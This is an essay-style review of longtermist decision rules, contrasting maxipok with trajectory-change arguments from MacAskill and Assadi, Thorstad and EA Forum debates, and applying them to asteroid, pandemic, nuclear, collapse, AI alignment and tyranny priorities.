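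Even the 50% threshold fails when the projects differ in size. Suppose the farming society is worth 10 again, but the shelters shift twenty percentage points of probability instead of one. They now gain 2, more than twice as much as the manuals. A funder who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe still gives them no credit, because the farming society also counts as an existential catastrophe.

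### Maxipok

Bostrom deliberately left such differences out of maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it "at best" a rule of thumb for setting priorities. Altruism is scarce, and people waste much of it on projects that feel good but achieve little. If preventing existential catastrophe does many orders of magnitude more good than anything else, a crude rule that directs people towards it can be useful even though it is sometimes wrong.

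Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can remove every existential risk, since a physical change that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago, for example, might destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore imminent extinction whatever anyone does, and maximin implies that everyone should enjoy the present as if there were no future. Maxipok avoids this absurd conclusion because it takes into account how probable the bad outcomes are.

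Beckstead (2013) raised an early objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Beckstead accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but denied that reducing existential risk must be the best way to increase what humanity achieves. A trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is, could also increase it. The forum page *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term only for "sticky" improvements that do not work by preventing existential catastrophe.

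### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi develop this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If every existential catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of the future is P × K, and the gain from the action is

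(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb) × Kb the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call Px × (Kx − Kb) its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In their example, Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

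On a scale where the undamaged future is worth 100, the world government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. It therefore lowers expected value by 4, from 99 to 95, yet maxipok implies choosing it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

This result depends on the damage lasting. If the government dissolved after a thousand years and had no lasting effects, a billion-year future would lose almost nothing, and creating the government would be the right choice.

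Because the formula sets the value of every existential catastrophe at 0, it assigns no value to the shelters in the invented example, which change the outcome from extinction to a farming society worth 10. Counting that gain of 0.1 requires a third term, for changes in how much value remains after a catastrophe.

### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Trajectory impact would hardly matter if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim *Dichotomy* and say that, if it is true, no action can move the future outside these two groups. They quote Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject all of them.

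One argument is that civilisations keep improving once they are good enough, so one that achieves 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. But a permanent dictator might never want to improve, and free people could fail to discover what is good, or discover it and not care.

A more careful version of the argument is that people's desire for their own comfort weakens as they get richer, but their desire to do good may not. In an extremely rich future, even someone who cared only slightly about doing good might therefore devote nearly everything to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other desires may be just as hard to satisfy. People might want to collect star systems, compete to be the richest, or build endless temples to their god. The argument gives a reason to expect most resources to go to insatiable desires, but no reason to expect those desires to be good.

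Another argument assumes that value has an upper limit, which most futures that avoid catastrophe might come close to. The limit would have to fall in a fairly narrow range, low enough for most future civilisations to approach but high enough that the present world is not already close to it. And if value has no lower limit, bad futures need not cluster near zero.

The last argument is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If this argument is right, a civilisation that didn't make valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did.

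The comparison has to be with the uses of matter that future people are likely to choose, not with all possible uses. Almost all possible uses are worthless, but people could still choose valuable ones, just as General Motors builds cars even though almost all arrangements of matter are not cars.

The evidence on whether some experiences are far more intense than others is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the felt intensity of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

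MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days are about one part in 1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years values the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine such an experience. There was little evolutionary pressure for humans to feel joy as intense as their worst pain, and other beings might be capable of such joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how weak the evidence is.

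Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the universe between them. If those who make valorium control 30% of the reachable stars and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future has about 30% of the value it could have. Raising their share to 31% would add another 1% of the possible value without changing the probability of catastrophe. The distances between stars might make territory easy to defend, so the initial division could last.

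A commenter in the paper's forum discussion pointed out that this argument could work the other way. If a vast number of groups divide the universe, their differences may average out, so that most futures have a similar total value and the main task is to survive until the division. This is a good reply if the groups' values vary independently, but it fails if an earlier event, such as the design of a widely copied AI system, influences all of them.

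MacAskill and Assadi's most general argument is that nobody knows which picture is right. Averaging a forecast that has two sharp clusters with one that spreads across the middle still leaves substantial probability in the middle. They acknowledge that Dichotomy could dominate the average if far more value is at stake when it is true, but this depends on how one compares value across moral theories.

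### Improving a future without catastrophe

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Some of these decisions would reduce existential risk. Others would concern the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, or how much power any one country or company has over advanced AI. People could also postpone permanent decisions, for instance by temporarily banning claims to territory in space or requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically.

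The 0.1% figure is also a threshold, but for how much a decision matters, not how bad an outcome is. It can include a small change to a very good future and exclude an extinction risk that is too unlikely. The summary *Against Maxipok* stresses that reducing existential risk remains as valuable as before in absolute terms.

Another forum commenter replied that maxipok is a heuristic, but the paper treats it as a claim that could be false. A heuristic can give the wrong answer in the Strong World Government case and still be worth using if it does better overall than the alternatives. The commenter wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, as well as proof that some exist. The commenter also suspected that Bostrom would never have accepted the strong version of maxipok that the paper attacks.

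The commenter also defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, under which *most* lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value and so already count as existential catastrophes. Exceptions would include an even division of the universe between groups that use it well and groups that waste it.

This reply is faithful to Bostrom's wording, but it brings maxipok much closer to MacAskill and Assadi's advice. One forum user estimated a 75% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and, if humanity avoids one, a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well. The user also thought a good but not great future would be worth comparatively little. If only an extremely good future counts as avoiding catastrophe, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.2 = 15%. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point raises this by 0.2 points, while raising the 20% to 21% adds 0.75 points. If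 the two improvements are equally easy, a supporter of maxipok who accepts these figures should work on what happens after humanity avoids a takeover.

A more practical defence of maxipok is that people can agree more easily on preventing disasters than on an ideal future. One commenter expected that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to choose them. Almost everybody has reasons to avoid dying in a pandemic, whatever they think about life on computers. This argument has less force against temporary bans and renewable treaties, which let countries cooperate without first deciding what they ultimately want.

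In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), philosophers and forum users debated this choice. One user suggested that preventing extinction is easier because it attracts more allies, but that improving humanity's values is more neglected, so more useful work remains to be done. MacAskill agreed and thought that neglect was the more important consideration. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. MacAskill calculated that, at that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. He did not expect anyone to spend that much, but thought that demand for protection would grow as the danger became clearer. By contrast, few people want to pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to the best use.

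Tremlett and another participant doubted the calculation because officials use the $10 million figure to compare much smaller investments in safety. They are right that the calculation cannot show what a country would pay to survive. MacAskill's point about neglect depends only on the weaker claim that people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies.

MacAskill also argued that people should not dismiss a new field as hopeless. A decade earlier, he had doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but research and new organisations had since made useful work possible. Tyler John, another participant, gave the "cynical and oversimplified" view that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He thought powerful people would resist any change that threatened them now, so changes that would shift power only in the future are more neglected,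 which counts in their favour.

Mogensen doubted that efforts to change values and institutions would have lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo such changes unless a lock-in prevents them. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen guessed that extinction is at least as likely. Whether trajectory changes should come first depends heavily on which is more likely, and neither could settle that with data.

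### When survivors keep some value

Not everyone who wants to compare these priorities accepts that preventing catastrophe is enormously valuable in the first place. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model, due to Ord, that treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. Each century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of ending humanity. The expected value of the future is then

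v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

In the model, an action that reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, is worth exactly f × v. Halving the risk is therefore worth half as much as a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the people it saves have a shorter expected future, and these effects cancel.

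Bostrom, by contrast, estimates that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He multiplies the reduction by the 10^16 lives that Earth could support over a billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that avoiding a catastrophe this century does not ensure that humanity survives the other ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who study existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

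Preventing catastrophe is far more valuable if the danger will soon pass. If a 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. *High risk, low reward* compares humanity's situation to that of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

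These calculations leave out survivors. Thorstad omits them because many of the estimates he examines do the same, the value that remains after other catastrophes may be small, and including that value would complicate the models. In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* predicts that including such catastrophes would have interesting consequences but not make reducing existential risk more important.

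A small extension of the model supports this. Suppose that the 20% risk per century consists of a 10% risk of extinction and a 10% risk of permanent collapse, and that the whole future of a collapse's survivors has some fixed value. The table gives the value of reducing each risk by one percentage point this century, with all values measured in centuries like the present one.

| Value of the survivors' future | Removing one point of extinction risk | Removing one point of collapse risk |
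|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Reducing both risks by a point is always worth 0.10, so reducing existential risk as a whole is no more important than before. How that value divides between preventing extinction and preventing collapse depends on how good the survivors' future would be. If that future has no value, the two are equally important. As it improves, preventing extinction becomes more valuable and preventing collapse less so.

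In the last row, preventing a collapse is worth nothing, because a civilisation facing a 20% risk every century can expect a future no better than that of the collapse's survivors. The survivors might farm for ten thousand years, with each century worth a tenth of a present one. If they lasted a billion years, as in the test case, the collapse would be an improvement.

Few people who fear collapse would accept this conclusion, but they can avoid it only by assuming that civilisation will become much safer. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, a safe future is worth about a thousand centuries, and the farmers' ten centuries are only about 1% of that. Collapse and extinction are then almost equally bad again, so the case for classing them together depends on civilisation's future being safe as well as large.

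*High risk, low reward* doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or space settlement will bring that safety soon enough. It does not assess the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because many people who expect the danger to end soon think AI will end it.

### Applying the rules to real choices

The next table compares four rules. "Civilisation" here includes one that AI systems run after humans have died out.

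| Work | Prevent human extinction | Preserve civilisation | Prevent existential catastrophe in the broad sense | Count value directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Counts, but the risk is small | Same | Same | Same |
| Pandemic defence | High priority | High priority | High priority | High priority |
| Preventing nuclear war | Lower priority if survivors are likely | Same | Depends on recovery | Depends on recovery and on what people rebuild |
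| Recovery after collapse | Counts only if it prevents later extinction | Same | High priority if recovery is in doubt | Same |
| AI alignment | Counts if a takeover would kill everyone | Does not count | Counts if a takeover would waste the future | Depends on what the AI systems would do |
| Resisting tyranny | Does not count in itself | Does not count in itself | Counts if the regime is permanent and destroys most of the value | Counts in proportion to the loss |

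**Asteroids.** A large enough asteroid would kill everyone, so all four rules give a reason to prevent the impact. Asteroid defence still ranks low because such an impact is unlikely. According to *High risk, low reward*, Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand. Even eliminating that risk would raise the expected value of the future by only about 0.01%, a tenth of what MacAskill and Assadi require of a grand challenge.

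But protecting against an unlikely danger can still be cost-effective. Thorstad cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that early efforts to detect asteroids cost fourteen cents for each life saved in expectation, counting future lives. Deflecting asteroids is riskier because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth, and Ord thinks researching it would be a bad idea.

An engineered pandemic could kill every human without leaving AI systems behind to continue civilisation. Mogensen suggested in Tremlett's symposium that this may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end. Most other species would survive, but he thought another was unlikely to evolve the kind of culture that develops advanced technology.

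Shelters could also protect people in a pandemic, but their value depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. On the scale from the invented example, if survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding a flourishing civilisation and otherwise farm for ever, their future is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival then gains 0.91, compared with 1 for moving it from extinction to no pandemic at all. If the survivors could never rebuild, the shelters' gain would be only 0.1.

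Whether pandemic defence should come before ordinary charity depends less on how existential catastrophe is defined than on how large the other existential risks are. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates this cost as $7,100 to $20,000, assuming that all existential risks together come to 20% per century. If they come to 1%, the cost is still $18 to $50. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

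**Nuclear war.** Someone who expects survivors and cares only about extinction will worry less about nuclear war than about an engineered pandemic. If the survivors' future is worth 91 out of 100, the war reduces the value of the long-term future by 9, apart from the immediate deaths. A policy would then have to reduce the chance of such a war by about eleven percentage points to do as much for the long-term future as a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction. If the chance of recovery is 40%, the survivors' future is worth 46, and reducing the chance of war by two points would be enough.

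Forum users disagree about how likely war is to leave survivors. One contributor to the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought the risk of literal extinction for intelligent life from Earth comes mostly from future war. Another answered the same debate question by saying that human extinction is very hard to bring about and that much work on global catastrophes is not specifically about extinction.

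**Recovery after collapse.** Seed stores, technical manuals and reserves of accessible coal do little to prevent extinction, unless they help survivors live through a later disaster. They matter much more under the broad definition. Suppose there is a 5% chance of collapse this century and better preparation would raise the chance of recovery from 85% to 90%. That would move 0.25 percentage points of probability from the farming society to flourishing, a gain of 0.225. If the chance of recovery is already 99.9%, preparation can add almost nothing.

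The definition of existential catastrophe matters most for work on AI alignment. If the effects of even wars and dictatorships eventually fade, only the end of civilisation affects the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who believes this has no reason to work on alignment, the highest priority on Ord's list, because misaligned AI systems could still carry on civilisation.

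The same difficulty arose when the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) asked whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve futures in which "we survive". A footnote defined "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life. One contributor therefore classed nearly all work on existential risk from AI as improving futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies. Tremlett had not meant the definition to cover every kind of AI, and wanted a world containing only unconscious machines to count as extinction.

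Estimates of the chance of extinction this century varied accordingly. The forum user finm put it at much less than 1%, partly because almost any AI system that killed humanity would survive. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for intelligent life from Earth at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who thought AI successors would probably not count as life or matter morally, put extinction at about 90% unless governments enforced a global ban on building superintelligence. Some of this gap reflects different forecasts about AI, and some reflects disagreement about whether a surviving machine counts as one of "us".

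Someone who counts value directly can avoid arguing about the word "extinction", but still has to judge how AI systems would use the world. For them, trying to make a takeover less harmful could also be worthwhile, even if it didn't help prevent one.

**Tyranny.** A cruel and permanent dictatorship is a high priority under the broad definition, but not for someone who only wants humanity to survive. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example is harder to classify because a permanent loss of 5% is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

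Comparing risks by how much value would be lost counts the 5% loss under a mild permanent regime without exaggerating it. Reducing the chance of such a regime by one percentage point gains 0.05% of the future's value in expectation, a twentieth of the gain from the same reduction in extinction risk. Preventing the regime should therefore come first only if the same effort would reduce its probability by more than twenty times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction.
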